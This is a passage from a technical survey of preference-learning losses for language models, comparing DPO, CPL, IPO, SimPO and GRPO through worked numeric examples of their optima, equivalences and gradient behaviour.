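The losses also differ at the start of training. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, the DPO margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. When the rater chose "Ramaphosa", the CPL margin is log 0.5 = −0.69 and the loss is 1.10. The average CPL loss over all raters, including the quarter who chose "Zuma", is 0.93. Both losses fall to 0.56 at their optimum.

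A strong reference policy can outweigh the raters' preference. If the model had started with probabilities of 0.04 for the preferred answer and 0.4 for the other, the DPO optimum would have a ratio of 0.3, and the trained model would still give a higher probability to the answer that three-quarters of raters rejected. Lowering β reduces the reference policy's relative influence. With β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' code, the raters' preference contributes a factor of about 59,000 and the ratio is about 5,900.

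The reference policy matters much more for long responses of unequal length. Suppose the preferred response has 100 tokens and the dispreferred one has 50, and both average a log-probability of −1 per token. With α = 0.1, plain CPL starts with scores of −10 and −5, so the margin is −5 and the loss is 5.0, mostly because one response is longer. DPO still starts at 0.69. Hejna and colleagues' robot segments avoid this problem because they all have the same number of moves.

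### Segments with many moves

The one-step argument extends to longer behaviour if every action has only one possible outcome. Taking action a_t in state s_t then always leads to the same next state, and

A*(s_t, a_t) = r_t + γ V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t)

Multiply this by γ^t and add it up over a segment of T moves. The value of each state in the middle appears twice, with a plus sign as the next state and with a minus sign as the current one, and these terms cancel:

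Σ γ^t A*(s_t, a_t) = Σ γ^t r_t + γ^T V*(s_T) − V*(s_0)

Mathematicians call a sum that collapses in this way a telescoping sum.

In attempt B, the gripper receives no reward and ends where it began, in a state with value 0.9. With γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is therefore 0 + 0.81 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.171. Adding the discounted advantages directly gives 0 + 0.9 × (−0.19), which is also −0.171.

Suppose the clip continues for two more forward moves, until the gripper reaches the handle. The reward of 1 arrives on the fourth move and is discounted to 0.729. The final state has a value of 0 because the attempt is over, so the summed advantages are again 0.729 − 0.9 = −0.171. Attempt A reaches the handle in two moves, with a return of 0.9 and summed advantages of 0. The two complete attempts therefore differ by 0.171 whether a rater compares returns or summed advantages.

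Knox and colleagues described this agreement for segments with a shared start, a completed task and no random outcomes, and *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) restates it. The identity also holds with an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, because it requires only that an action's value equal its reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

Complete responses to one prompt meet all these conditions, since adding a token to a text has only one possible result and an end marker finishes the response. A rater who judges by regret therefore makes the same choices as one who judges by total reward, so ordinary preference data for language models cannot show which assumption is correct.

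### Tokens as actions

Because the log-probabilities of tokens add up, the log-ratio in the DPO loss is also a sum over tokens:

β log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = β Σ log [π_θ(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)]

Here a_t is the next token and s_t is the prompt together with the tokens written so far. The right-hand side is the KL-constrained CPL score with no discounting. The two losses are therefore the same function of the same probabilities, regardless of what raters care about. The code printed in the DPO paper takes one log-probability per response, which for a language model is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens.

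Plain CPL applied to tokens corresponds to DPO with a reference policy that is uniform over all complete responses up to some maximum length. A reference policy that picks each token uniformly is different, because it gives long responses lower probabilities than short ones. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each additional token lowers a response's log-probability by 10.8.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived DPO a second time, with tokens as the actions. Three of the four authors had also worked on CPL. They wanted to remove a mismatch between DPO, which treats a whole response as a single action, and standard RLHF, in which PPO updates the policy token by token. They assume that each token can earn a reward and that raters judge a response by the total. Solving the telescoping identity for the rewards, with γ = 1 and a final value of zero, gives

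Σ r_t = V*(s_0) + β Σ log [π*(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)]

Both responses start from the same prompt, so V*(s_0) cancels, leaving the DPO loss. Hejna and colleagues had derived this loss by assuming that raters judge by regret, whereas the 2024 derivation assumes that they judge by reward.

A small example shows how the optimal policy can solve the credit assignment problem at the token level. Suppose a model writes two letters, each X or O, and the reference policy picks each letter with probability 0.5. Only XX earns a reward, which is 1 and comes at the end. With β = 1, the value is 0.357 before the first letter, 0.620 after an X and 0 after an O. The optimal policy writes X first with probability 0.65 and follows it with another X with probability 0.73. Its log-ratios against the reference for XX are 0.263 for the first letter and 0.380 for the second. The first X has a positive log-ratio,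 although it earns nothing itself, because it makes the reward more likely. For XO, the log-ratios are 0.263 and −0.620, so only the O is penalized.

The log-ratios are an example of reward shaping. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, for any function Φ of the state. Rearranging the token-level equations gives

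β log [π*(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)] = r_t + V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t)

which is the original reward shaped by V*. Over a complete response the added terms telescope to −V*(s_0), a constant for each prompt, so shaping does not change which response raters prefer. In their 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues conclude that DPO can learn the best policy for any token-level reward, as long as the comparisons start from the same state and run to the end.

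The same result means that we cannot tell from comparisons of complete responses where in a response the reward arises. In the two-letter example, the rewards could instead be 0.62 for a first X, 0.38 for a second X and −0.62 for an O that follows an X. Every complete response would have the same total reward as before, so raters would choose in the same way and the best policy would be unchanged.

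In their 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues also prove that each token-level reward function has exactly one matching set of optimal action values. The proof works backwards from the end of a text and requires that the process never return to an earlier state. Text meets this condition because every action adds a token, but a gripper can move forward and then back to where it was. They say that the proof does not hold for MDPs in general. Earlier methods that recovered rewards from action values, including Hejna and Sadigh's inverse preference learning, relied on a discount factor below 1 instead.

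Whether a trained model assigns credit correctly depends on its data, since any policy is optimal for some reward function. The paper gives little direct evidence of correct credit assignment. The authors trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on preferences between whole summaries of Reddit posts, then examined its log-ratios token by token. One post described an entry-level job offer of $38,000. When they changed a correct summary to mention $250,000 and a management position, the log-ratios were low for the altered words and changed little elsewhere. Two other posts gave similar results, but how often this works can't be judged from three chosen examples, and the authors call for a larger study.

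*Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses the token-level form to reduce false descriptions of images. It changes the weight on a token's log-probability when the model seems to rely on language patterns rather than the image. Once the weights differ between tokens, the sum no longer equals the log-ratio of the whole response, so the loss is not ordinary DPO.

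### Searching for probable responses

If the token-level derivation is right, the trained policy can also guide a search. Some systems improve their answers by exploring many continuations and using a separately trained value function to keep the promising ones. For a search over the next K tokens, such a system maximises

Σ [ r_t + β log π_ref(a_t | s_t) ] + V*(s_K)

Substituting the shaped reward turns this into V*(s_0) + β Σ log π*(a_t | s_t). The prompt fixes the first term, so the best continuation is the one with the highest probability under the optimal policy, and no separate value function is needed.

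Rafailov and colleagues tested this with beam search, which extends several partial responses in parallel and keeps the most probable ones at each step. They trained models on the Reddit summaries with three values of β, then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the preferred summaries in the dataset. Keeping five beams instead of one raised the win rate by 10–15%, which they say is comparable to published gains from search with a separate value function. With more beams, the win rate fell and the summaries became much longer.

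They attribute the decline to over-optimisation. A model's probabilities only approximate those of the optimal policy, and a more thorough search is more likely to find responses to which the model assigns too high a probability. This fits the derivation, but testing only models trained with DPO weakens the evidence. The test cannot show how much of the improvement beam search would also have produced in the reference model.

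### Where the match breaks

The agreement between regret and reward depends on the responses being complete, starting from the same point and having deterministic outcomes. Without these conditions, a preference can mean different things depending on whether the rater is judging regret or reward.

When a segment stops midway, its final state still has value. In the original clips of attempts A and B, the gap in return is 0.9 but the gap in summed advantages is only 0.171, because B ends in a position from which the gripper can still reach the handle. In the two-letter example, suppose raters see only the first letter. Neither X nor O has produced any reward yet, so raters who judge by reward split evenly, while those who judge by regret pick X 65% of the time. Fitting the DPO loss to the even split would give X a probability of 0.5, although the best policy gives it a probability of 0.65.

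The KL penalty also changes the regret model for unfinished segments, because the value of the final state becomes what a policy kept close to the reference could achieve from there. For the model to hold, a rater would have to judge an unfinished answer by how well this restricted policy would complete it, rather than by the best possible completion.

Different starting states cause a similar problem. Suppose one clip shows the gripper moving forward from one step away, and another from three steps away. Both moves are optimal, so the ordinary regret model predicts that raters have no preference. The partial-return model predicts that 73% of raters pick the first clip, because it contains a reward of 1 and the second contains none. In DPO, the equivalent would be comparing answers to different prompts, where the two normalisers no longer cancel. Hejna and colleagues drew their robot segments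 at random from recorded attempts, so most pairs start in different states and many stop midway. The derivation of CPL from regret covers such pairs, unlike the derivation of DPO from rewards.

Random outcomes break the telescoping identity itself. An action's value uses the average value of the next state, while the recorded behaviour contains the state that actually followed. The return of a segment therefore includes an extra term for each move:

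γ^(t+1) × [ V*(actual next state) − average V*(next state) ]

This is the luck that Knox and colleagues illustrated with a lottery ticket, and it does not cancel when two segments had different luck.

Suppose an agent can answer from memory, earning a reward of 6, or run a web search, which has a 50% chance of finding a useful page and earning 10 and otherwise earns nothing. Searching earns 5 on average, so answering from memory is better by 1. Raters who judge by the result prefer a successful search to a memory answer 98% of the time and a failed search 0.2% of the time, so they prefer searching 49% of the time overall. Fitting DPO only to the agent's choice between searching and answering from memory then gives a reward difference of 0.03 instead of 1. With β = 1, this multiplies the odds of answering from memory by 1.03 instead of the correct 2.7. If raters judged the decision itself,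 they would prefer memory 73% of the time, and KL-constrained CPL would recover the correct policy.

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) met this problem in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* when they extended DPO to models that solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter. Each action is a piece of reasoning and code, and the next state includes the interpreter's output. They apply the KL penalty only to what the model writes and leave the interpreter's tokens out of the loss. Their derivation contains an additional term from the randomness of the environment, so the simple loss is valid only when transitions are deterministic. That is usually a safe assumption for calculations in code, but less so for web pages, which change, or for people, who give different replies to the same message.

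Treating the whole exchange as one large action hides the difficulty but does not remove it. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) derives a DPO loss for complete sequences of reasoning and tool use, with a normaliser that sums over all such sequences. If tool outputs were random, the closed-form optimum would make lucky outputs more probable, which an agent cannot do. The paper instead identifies the limitation that one preference for a whole sequence gives only coarse guidance about its steps.

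*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an objection to optimal advantages from the developers of a later method, policy-labeled preference learning. They argue that using optimal advantages can mix up uncertainty in the environment with the behaviour of the policy that produced the data, especially when the data come from several policies. Their method therefore takes into account which policy produced the data.

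Unlike in these cases, regret and return can still agree under discounting. With γ = 0.9, the complete gripper attempts had the same gap of 0.171 under both models. But the discounted CPL score is no longer the log-ratio of a whole response. With γ = 0.99, the hundredth token has 37% of the weight of the first, whereas DPO weights them equally.

For agents that take several turns, *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) proposes another way of discounting. Its method, DMPO, penalises departures in how often the agent visits each combination of state and action. The normaliser in this derivation is the same in every state, so it adds up over the turns and does not cancel directly when one attempt is longer than the other. The resulting loss multiplies the log-ratio at turn t of T by

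γ^t × (1 − γ^(T−t)) / (1 − γ^T)

For four turns with γ = 0.9, the DMPO weights are 1, 0.71, 0.45 and 0.21, compared with 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 in KL-constrained CPL. As γ approaches 1, the DMPO weights approach 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, so removing the discount does not turn the DMPO loss into DPO applied to the whole attempt. With a single turn, the weight is 1 and the DMPO loss is the same as the DPO loss.

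*SDPO* (2025), which applies DPO to selected segments of a conversation, argues that DMPO's discount factor has no place in the preference model because each combination of history and reply in a conversation is unique. This shows at most that the mathematics does not require a discount, and it leaves open whether people give less weight to later turns. The paper also describes an earlier method, exploration-based trajectory optimization, whose loss sums the log-ratios of all the turns with equal weight. That loss is KL-constrained CPL with turns as actions and γ = 1. For deterministic tasks, the telescoping identity justifies it even when the two attempts have different numbers of turns.

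## Which preference losses are equivalent, and in what sense

KL-constrained CPL and DPO assign the same loss to every policy on every preference pair when segments are one step long, α = β, and both use the same reference policy. Papers on preference learning also use "equivalent" for weaker relations, which support weaker conclusions.

Two losses with different values can still train a policy the same way if they produce the same updates. SPIN (2024) treats a human-written answer as preferred and an answer sampled from the model as dispreferred. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the SPIN loss uses the margin directly instead of passing it through the logistic function, the average update is the same as in plain imitation of the human answers. The sampled answers contribute nothing to the average update because probabilities sum to 1, which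 makes the average gradient of log π over the policy's own samples zero.

Two losses share an optimum if the same policy minimises both, given unlimited data and a policy class that includes every policy. Training can still proceed differently under each. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, replacing the DPO loss with the squared difference between the margin and the log-odds of the raters' choice, log (p / (1 − p)), does not change the best policy. But if 75% of raters prefer a response and the margin has overshot to 5, the slope of the squared loss is 7.8, compared with 0.24 for DPO.

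Two losses make the same predictions if their fitted policies imply the same probability that raters pick each response, even if the policies themselves differ. In the example of the South African president, plain CPL and DPO predicted the same preferences, but CPL made "Ramaphosa" 3 times as probable as "Zuma", while DPO made it 1.5 times as probable. Changing β in DPO also changes the fitted policy but not the predictions.

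### Scores and functions

Most preference losses combine a way of scoring responses with a function of the margin. Let d be the gap in raw log-probability between the preferred and dispreferred responses, and let ρ be the same gap relative to the reference policy:

d = log π_θ(y⁺ | x) − log π_θ(y⁻ | x)

ρ = d − [log π_ref(y⁺ | x) − log π_ref(y⁻ | x)]

In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) treat preference learning as binary classification, predicting which of two responses the rater picked. Each of the many losses statisticians use for this task, written as a function f, gives a preference loss f(βρ). The logistic loss gives DPO. The squared loss (βρ − 1)² gives identity preference optimization (IPO; Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023). The hinge loss max(0, 1 − βρ), used in support vector machines, gives a version of SLiC-HF (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues,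 2023). Tang and colleagues also list three classification losses that nobody had yet used for preferences. They call the whole family convex, but one of the three, the Savage loss, cannot be convex because it always lies between 0 and 1.

| Loss | Log-probabilities | Combined by | Function | Loss for one pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | raw | discounted sum | logistic | −log σ(αd) for one step |
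| KL-constrained CPL | relative to reference | discounted sum | logistic | −log σ(αρ) for one step |
| DPO | relative to reference | sum | logistic | −log σ(βρ) |
| IPO | relative to reference | sum | squared | (ρ − 1/(2τ))² |
| SLiC-HF | raw | sum | hinge | max(0, δ − d), plus an imitation term |
| SLiC as Tang and colleagues write it | relative to reference | sum | hinge | max(0, 1 − βρ) |
| CPO | raw | sum | logistic | −log σ(βd) − log π_θ(y⁺ \| x) |
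| SimPO | raw | average per token | logistic | −log σ(βd̄ − m) |

Here τ sets the strength of IPO's penalty, δ and m are target margins, and d̄ is the gap between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token.

With β = 2τ, Tang and colleagues' version of the IPO loss is the original multiplied by 4τ², so the best policy is the same and the updates differ only in size. Their version of the SLiC loss differs from the original because it adds a reference policy and leaves out the imitation term.

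CPO's preference term is exactly the plain one-step CPL loss with α = β. *InPars+* (2025), which applies CPO to generating training data for search engines, describes the term as DPO with a uniform reference policy, which gives the same loss. The full CPO loss is not CPL, because its imitation term depends on the probability of the preferred response itself, not only on the ratio of that probability to the rejected response's.

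Xu and colleagues cite the CPL paper, but they derive CPO from DPO. According to *InPars+*, CPO approximates DPO by minimising an upper bound on its loss. The bound holds up to a constant that training cannot change. But minimising the bound need not lead to the same policy as minimising DPO's loss, as the ratios of 3 and 1.5 for "Ramaphosa" show. Swamy and colleagues train with CPO's preference term, setting β = 1, and call it DPO without a reference. CPL on complete responses, CPO's preference term and reference-free DPO therefore have the same formula.

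*SimPO* (2024) also drops the reference policy, but divides each response's log-probability by its length. If two responses have 100 and 50 tokens and both average −1 per token, the difference in average log-probability, d̄, is 0, whereas the difference in total log-probability, d, is −50. When both segments have the same number of moves, as in the CPL robot experiments, the division only changes the scale. SimPO without a target margin would then be identical to undiscounted CPL with α equal to β divided by the number of moves.

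SimPO's target margin m changes more than the scale. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives SimPO's preference probability as σ(βd̄ − m), but under this formula the probabilities of the two possible outcomes sum to less than 1. With m = 1, two equally scored responses each win with probability 0.27. If 75% of raters prefer one response, the same margin raises the ideal gap in scores from 1.10, the raters' log-odds, to 1.78, so SimPO does not recover those log-odds even with unlimited data.

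### How large the margin should be

Tang and colleagues prove that the policy that minimises f(βρ) is also the best KL-penalised policy for the reward model that minimises the same f. This extends the original argument for DPO to IPO and SLiC. The result relates one-stage and two-stage training with the same f, and does not imply that different choices of f lead to the same policy. The table gives the ideal value of βρ for a single pair of responses.

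| Raters who prefer y⁺ | Logistic | Squared | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 100% | infinite | 1 | 1 or more |

The logistic, squared and hinge losses all favour the response that most raters preferred. If a fraction p of raters preferred it, the logistic loss recovers the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and the squared loss recovers the majority's lead, 2p − 1. The hinge loss gives the same margin for a narrow majority as for a large one.

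A different penalty can make IPO agree with DPO on one pair but usually not on several. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the best policy under IPO:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(average probability that y wins / τ)

Suppose three responses have rewards of 5, 1 and 0, raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, and each response is compared equally often with all three, including itself. The average win probabilities are 0.825, 0.416 and 0.259. DPO makes the log-ratio gap between the first and second responses 4 times the gap between the second and third, while IPO makes it 2.6 times, for any τ. A win probability cannot exceed 1, so IPO compresses large differences in reward. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the average win probability as the reward that IPO implicitly maximises.

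IPO's optimum also depends on which opponents a response is compared with, while DPO's does not if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the comparisons cover every response. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that when the model fails, DPO still has a unique optimal policy for any sampling scheme that includes every response, but generally not one with a closed form. Under that policy, each response's implied average win rate equals its actual average win rate, with opponents weighted by how often they appear. Collecting different comparisons can therefore change the optimal policy even if preferences stay the same.

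Near the reference policy, the smooth losses behave more alike. For small ρ,

f(βρ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0) βρ + ½ f″(0) β²ρ²

The first-order term pushes the margin up, since f′(0) is negative, and the squared term pulls it back towards zero. The ratio |f″(0) / f′(0)| measures the strength of this pull. It is 1 for the squared loss and ½ for the logistic loss, so early in training DPO resembles IPO with half the value of β. The approximation breaks down as the policy moves away from the reference, and it does not apply to the hinge loss, which is piecewise linear.

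### Unanimous preferences

If every rater prefers the same response, DPO has no finite optimum. Its loss keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.69 at a margin of 0 to 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10. The ideal policy gives the dispreferred response zero probability for any positive β and any reference policy that gives both responses nonzero probability. The KL penalty from which DPO is derived doesn't prevent this, because under the Bradley–Terry model unanimous choices imply an infinite difference in reward, which outweighs any finite penalty.

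IPO's ideal margin stays finite, at ρ = 1/(2τ). Suppose every rater prefers "Ramaphosa", which the reference policy makes half as probable as "Zuma". With τ = 0.1, ρ is 5 and the trained model makes "Ramaphosa" 74 times as probable as "Zuma". With τ = 1, ρ is 0.5 and "Ramaphosa" is only 0.82 times as probable, so the model still gives a higher probability to the answer everyone rejected. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that this happens whenever the reference policy's log-probability gap in favour of the dispreferred response exceeds 1/(2τ).

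Tang and colleagues illustrate the contrast with three responses, a uniform reference policy and raters who always rank the first response above the second and the second above the third. DPO drives the probability of the first response towards 1. For IPO with τ = 1, the optimal probabilities are 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. The hinge loss stops changing the policy once every margin reaches its target.

Azar and colleagues argued that leaving out the reward model removes an important source of regularisation. A reward model trained for a limited time gives even a unanimous pair a finite difference in reward, so the KL penalty in the second stage still has an effect. Tang and colleagues replied that real preferences are almost never deterministic, so the logistic loss behaves reasonably well in practice. That is true of large groups of raters, but many datasets contain only one label per pair, which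 makes every pair look unanimous. A sufficiently flexible policy could then push every margin towards infinity. Early stopping and parameter sharing across pairs probably do more than β to prevent this.

A finite margin does not guarantee that the policy stays near the reference. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio of two responses' probabilities but not the probability of either one.

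### Does two-stage training reach the same policy?

Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO and two-stage training have the same optimum if the reward model and the policy have matching classes, meaning that the reward functions available to the first stage are exactly the log-probabilities of responses under the available policies. Suppose the second stage maximises reward plus entropy, without a reference policy. The first stage finds the reward log π̂ that best fits the comparisons, where π̂ is one of the available policies. The second stage then maximises that reward plus entropy, which gives π̂ for the same reason as in the consistency proof for CPL. Fitting the policy directly to the comparisons also gives π̂.

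This argument works with any number of comparisons, however poorly they cover the possible responses. With a reference policy, Swamy and colleagues must also assume that the best of all possible policies is in the class. Both results require exact optimisation.

Real reward models do not satisfy the matching condition exactly, because their scores need not be sums of log-probabilities that a policy assigns to successive tokens. To test how much this matters, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia language models on the Reddit summarisation data, using DPO in both an offline and an online arm. In the offline arm, they used the human comparisons directly. In the online arm, they first trained a reward model on the same comparisons, then used it to rank 25 new summaries of each post and ran DPO on the best and worst. Both arms started from the same model and took the same number of steps, but GPT-4o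 preferred the online model's summaries more often. Online DPO also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without new human labels.

Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. If training finds a simple reward function, the second stage only has to consider policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches all policies. They prove that two-stage training is then equivalent to fitting the comparisons within this smaller set, provided the set contains the policies that the proof needs. In support, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as a reward model the same size as the policy. They claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the alternatives they tested.

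Losses with the same optimum can also differ in how training approaches it. Tang and colleagues show that following the gradient of the KL penalty is equivalent to reducing squared log-ratios on responses drawn from the current policy. Offline losses reduce them only on responses in the dataset. In a toy example where training can only shift the reference distribution sideways, the KL divergence is zero only when there is no shift, but the offline penalty has other low points at large shifts. Gradient descent could settle at one of these, even though both penalties have their global minimum at the reference policy.

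### Equivalent rewards and restricted policies

Rafailov and colleagues group rewards that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt into equivalence classes. When the policy is unrestricted, a class can be defined either by the preferences its rewards predict or by their best policy, with the same result. Language models have far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so they cannot represent every policy. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that the two definitions then no longer give the same classes.

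Their example has three responses to one prompt, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. At θ = 0 all three responses are equally probable and the average reward is 1. With this policy, raising the probability of the first response relative to the third always lowers the probability of the second.

With β = 10, two-stage training moves θ to about −0.05, which raises the probability of the best response from 0.333 to 0.350 and the average reward to 1.017. DPO, by contrast, trains the policy to match how often raters prefer each response in a pair. If almost all comparisons are between the first and third responses, the policy has to put the first ahead of the third by a margin of 1, so θ rises to about 0.1. The probability of the best response then falls to 0.301 and the average reward to 0.968,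 below where training started. Neither more data of the same kind nor a better optimiser would help.

If all three pairs are equally common, DPO moves θ to about −0.043, close to the two-stage answer. It moves θ in the wrong direction once the comparison between the first and third responses is more than about 3.6 times as common as each of the others. With an unrestricted policy, these frequencies would not affect the optimum.

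In general, Gopalan and colleagues show, DPO chooses from the rewards that the policy class can express the one whose predictions are closest to the raters' choices, weighting each pair by its frequency. Two-stage training ignores any part of the reward that cannot affect the choice of parameters. In the example, the rewards 1, 2 and 0 are the sum of two parts:

(1, 2, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0)

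The policy can express the first part of the reward. The second part does not affect the best θ when θ is small, because the gain from one of the first two responses cancels the loss from the other. Two-stage training produces the same policy from rewards that differ only in the second part, although those rewards predict different preferences. DPO has one parameter to fit both parts.

Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the score of each response in the dataset. A penalty keeps these numbers close to the directions that do not affect the best policy, so they can account for the second part while the policy accounts for the first. AuxDPO was more accurate than DPO in all twelve of their comparisons using language models. The proofs assume a large β, which keeps the policy near its starting point, and the example has only one parameter. A large network can fit nearly every pair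 in a typical dataset, so it is unclear how often such a direct conflict occurs in real models.

### Preferences that no score can explain

Greater capacity cannot help if the preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three responses. Two-thirds of raters prefer the first to the second, two-thirds prefer the second to the third, and two-thirds prefer the third to the first. Each majority has log-odds of log 2, so the three log-odds add up to 2.08. In the Bradley–Terry model, log-odds are differences between scores, which always add up to zero around such a cycle, so no scores can reproduce these preferences.

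DPO minimizes its loss here by leaving the reference policy unchanged and predicting a 50% chance for every pair. Its loss is then 0.693, whereas a model that predicted the true preference probabilities would have a loss of 0.637. IPO's loss is a different function, but it has the same optimum here because every response wins half the time on average.

Preferences can fail the triangle condition without forming a cycle. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the first response to the second, 60% prefer the second to the third, and 60% prefer the first to the third. These majorities form a consistent ranking, but given the first two figures, the Bradley–Terry model requires the last to be 69%.

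Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how far preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model by the average squared sum of log-odds around random triangles, which they call triangle-curl. It is zero exactly when the model holds. A flexible enough score can bring the loss to within triangle-curl divided by 24 of its lowest possible value. In Dong and colleagues' example, with responses drawn uniformly and sometimes compared with themselves, this bound is 0.040 and the actual excess is 0.038. Wills and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the excess that holds however flexible the score is, but only for bounded scores and preferences that stay away from 0% and 100%. Their analysis of triangle-curl excludes unanimous preferences.

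Dong and colleagues go further, arguing that a richer representation of responses can make the fit worse because it exposes cycles that a coarser one hides. But a reward model can ignore extra features, so with unlimited data and exact fitting, adding them cannot raise the lowest achievable loss. In their example, a representation that cannot distinguish the first response from the third reaches the same minimum loss, 0.693, as one that distinguishes all three. If richer representations do worse in practice, the cause must be limited data or inexact fitting.

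### Group-based reinforcement learning

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, samples several responses to one prompt. It scores each response by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, then raises or lowers the response's log-probability in proportion to that score. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe this as contrastive learning and connect it to DPO in *It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO*.

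The connection is easiest to see when each response is either right or wrong. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) rewrites the GRPO objective as a contrast between the correct and incorrect samples. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* derives the update for a group of K responses, of which m are correct and n are incorrect, leaving out the clipping that limits each step:

(√(mn) / K) × (average gradient of log π over correct responses − average over incorrect ones)

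With one correct and one incorrect response, the factor is ½. The DPO update for the same pair is

β σ(−βρ) × (gradient of log π for the correct response − gradient for the incorrect one)

At the start of training ρ is 0, so with β = 1 DPO's factor is also ½ and the two updates are identical. When ρ reaches 3, DPO's factor has fallen to 0.05, while GRPO's is still ½.

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* calls the methods pairwise equivalent up to positive weighting, meaning that each pair pushes the policy in the same direction under both. But the total update can still point in opposite directions if raters disagree. Suppose the two sampled answers are "Ramaphosa" and "Zuma", the one that a rater picks earns a reward of 1, and 75% of raters pick "Ramaphosa". The average GRPO update favours "Ramaphosa" with a factor of 0.25 at any margin, so training continues until the model never answers "Zuma".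 DPO's average factor is

0.75 σ(−ρ) − 0.25 σ(ρ)

This is also 0.25 at the start, but it reaches zero at ρ = 1.10 and is negative beyond that. GRPO and DPO therefore take the same first step here but have different optima. Many versions of GRPO include a KL penalty, which would stop the policy before it reached certainty, but generally at a different point from DPO.

With right-or-wrong rewards and fresh samples from the current policy, the average update of two-sample GRPO is exactly the gradient of the probability of a correct answer, so it is ordinary reinforcement learning. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that in larger groups, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts. With two samples, the division has no such effect because the standard deviation is ½ whenever one answer is correct and the other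 is incorrect.

If all samples in a group earn the same reward, the group provides no signal. For a problem that the model solves 10% of the time, only 18% of two-sample groups contain both a correct and an incorrect answer, compared with 81% of groups of sixteen. Even so, Wu and colleagues report that training with groups of two worked about as well as training with groups of sixteen, while using an eighth as many samples and cutting training time by more than 70%.

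## What training does to the preferred and dispreferred behaviour

The results so far mostly concern the final policy, assuming it is flexible enough and trained on unlimited data. In practice, the preferred behaviour often becomes less probable during training, even as the policy ranks more pairs correctly.

### The gradient

Gradient descent changes the policy's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For a pair with margin m, the direction of the CPL update without discounting is

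α σ(−m) × (g⁺ − g⁻)

Here g⁺ is the gradient of the preferred segment's log-probability, the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, and g⁻ is the corresponding gradient for the dispreferred segment. Each update therefore pushes the preferred segment's log-probability up and the dispreferred segment's down.

The factor σ(−m) is the probability that the policy assigns to the wrong choice. It is 0.95 when the margin is −3 and shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs that the policy ranks wrongly have the most influence. The DPO update has the same form, with β in place of α. The reference policy is fixed, so it affects only the weight, not g⁺ or g⁻.

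In the simplest kind of policy, every action in every state has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that number. Suppose a rater prefers moving the gripper forward to moving it back from the same position. The margin is then α times the difference between the two logits. An update raises the logit for forward by some small amount δ, lowers the logit for back by δ and leaves the logit for staying put alone. To a first approximation, the log-probabilities change by

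forward: +δ (1 − p_forward + p_back)

back: −δ (1 + p_forward − p_back)

A step always raises the probability of the preferred action and lowers that of the dispreferred one. For example, if forward is preferred to back, and forward, back and staying put start with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, a step with δ = 0.1 changes them to 0.440, 0.360 and 0.199.

### When both probabilities fall

This guarantee fails even with two moves. Suppose that in the preferred clip the gripper stays put and then moves forward, while in the dispreferred clip it stays put twice. The first moves are identical and cancel from the margin, so the update makes moving forward more likely and staying put less likely at that position. With δ = 0.1, the probability of moving forward rises from 0.4 to 0.432 and that of staying put falls from 0.2 to 0.177. The dispreferred clip's probability falls from 0.040 to 0.031.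 The preferred clip's probability also falls, from 0.080 to 0.076, because its first move is staying put. The ratio of the preferred clip's probability to the dispreferred clip's still rises from 2 to 2.4.

For any policy, a small step on one pair changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

preferred: |g⁺|² − g⁺·g⁻

dispreferred: g⁺·g⁻ − |g⁻|²

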